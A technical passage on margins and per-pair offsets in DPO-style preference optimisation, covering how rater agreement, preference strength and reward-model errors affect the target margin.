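In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference and the agreement among raters are the same quantity, because the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other. In practice they can differ. Almost everyone prefers an answer without a typo, though few care much about it. Raters may also split evenly between a blunt reply and a gentle one, even though each feels strongly.

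Difference in meaning is a poor substitute for either. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how to relieve stress from work. One answer suggests hiking at weekends and the other stretching during breaks. Their rewards are close, at 0.9 and 0.8, but the advice differs enough that SA-DPO could give the pair a large offset. The opposite happens when one wrong digit spoils a maths solution. The embedding barely changes, but every careful rater would reject the solution. Edit distance has the same weakness for code, where a missing bracket can stop a program from running.

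If the goal is to match the RLHF optimum, the margin should equal the log-odds of the raters' votes. Using this value as an offset in the loss overshoots when the labels already reflect the split. For a pair on which 73% agree, the right margin is 1, but the logistic loss with an offset of 1 on every label is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. If the goal is to avoid serious mistakes, strength of preference is a better guide, since votes don't measure how bad the losing answer is.

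An estimate of the right margin is most useful when each pair has only one label. The direct way to use it is as a target at which the push stops, for instance with the squared loss (m − γ)², where m is the margin and γ is the estimate. *Robust Preference Optimization*, discussed earlier, does this with reward model scores. The push depends on how far the margin is from the estimate, so a near-identical pair with a target of 0.5 would stop at 0.5 if trained alone.

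Any error in the estimate carries over to the model. If a target is too large by 1, the squared loss leaves the margin too large by 1, and an offset does nearly the same after long training. At β = 0.1, that excess margin multiplies the odds of the chosen response by an extra factor of 22,000. Preference strength is also hard to estimate. When GPT-4.1 judged which of two preferences was stronger, it agreed with UltraFeedback's scores 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

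Per-pair offsets can also amplify labelling errors. ODPO takes both the label and the offset from one reward model, so that model's most confident mistakes get the largest offsets. A mislabelled pair with an offset of 3 starts with a push of 0.95 in the wrong direction, compared with 0.5 without an offset. Methods that rely on the trained model's own margins have no independent check on those margins. Once the model has memorised a wrong label, its margin on that pair is wide, so γ-PO raises the pair's offset, and DPO-PoP can use the same inflated margin as the offset for other pairs.
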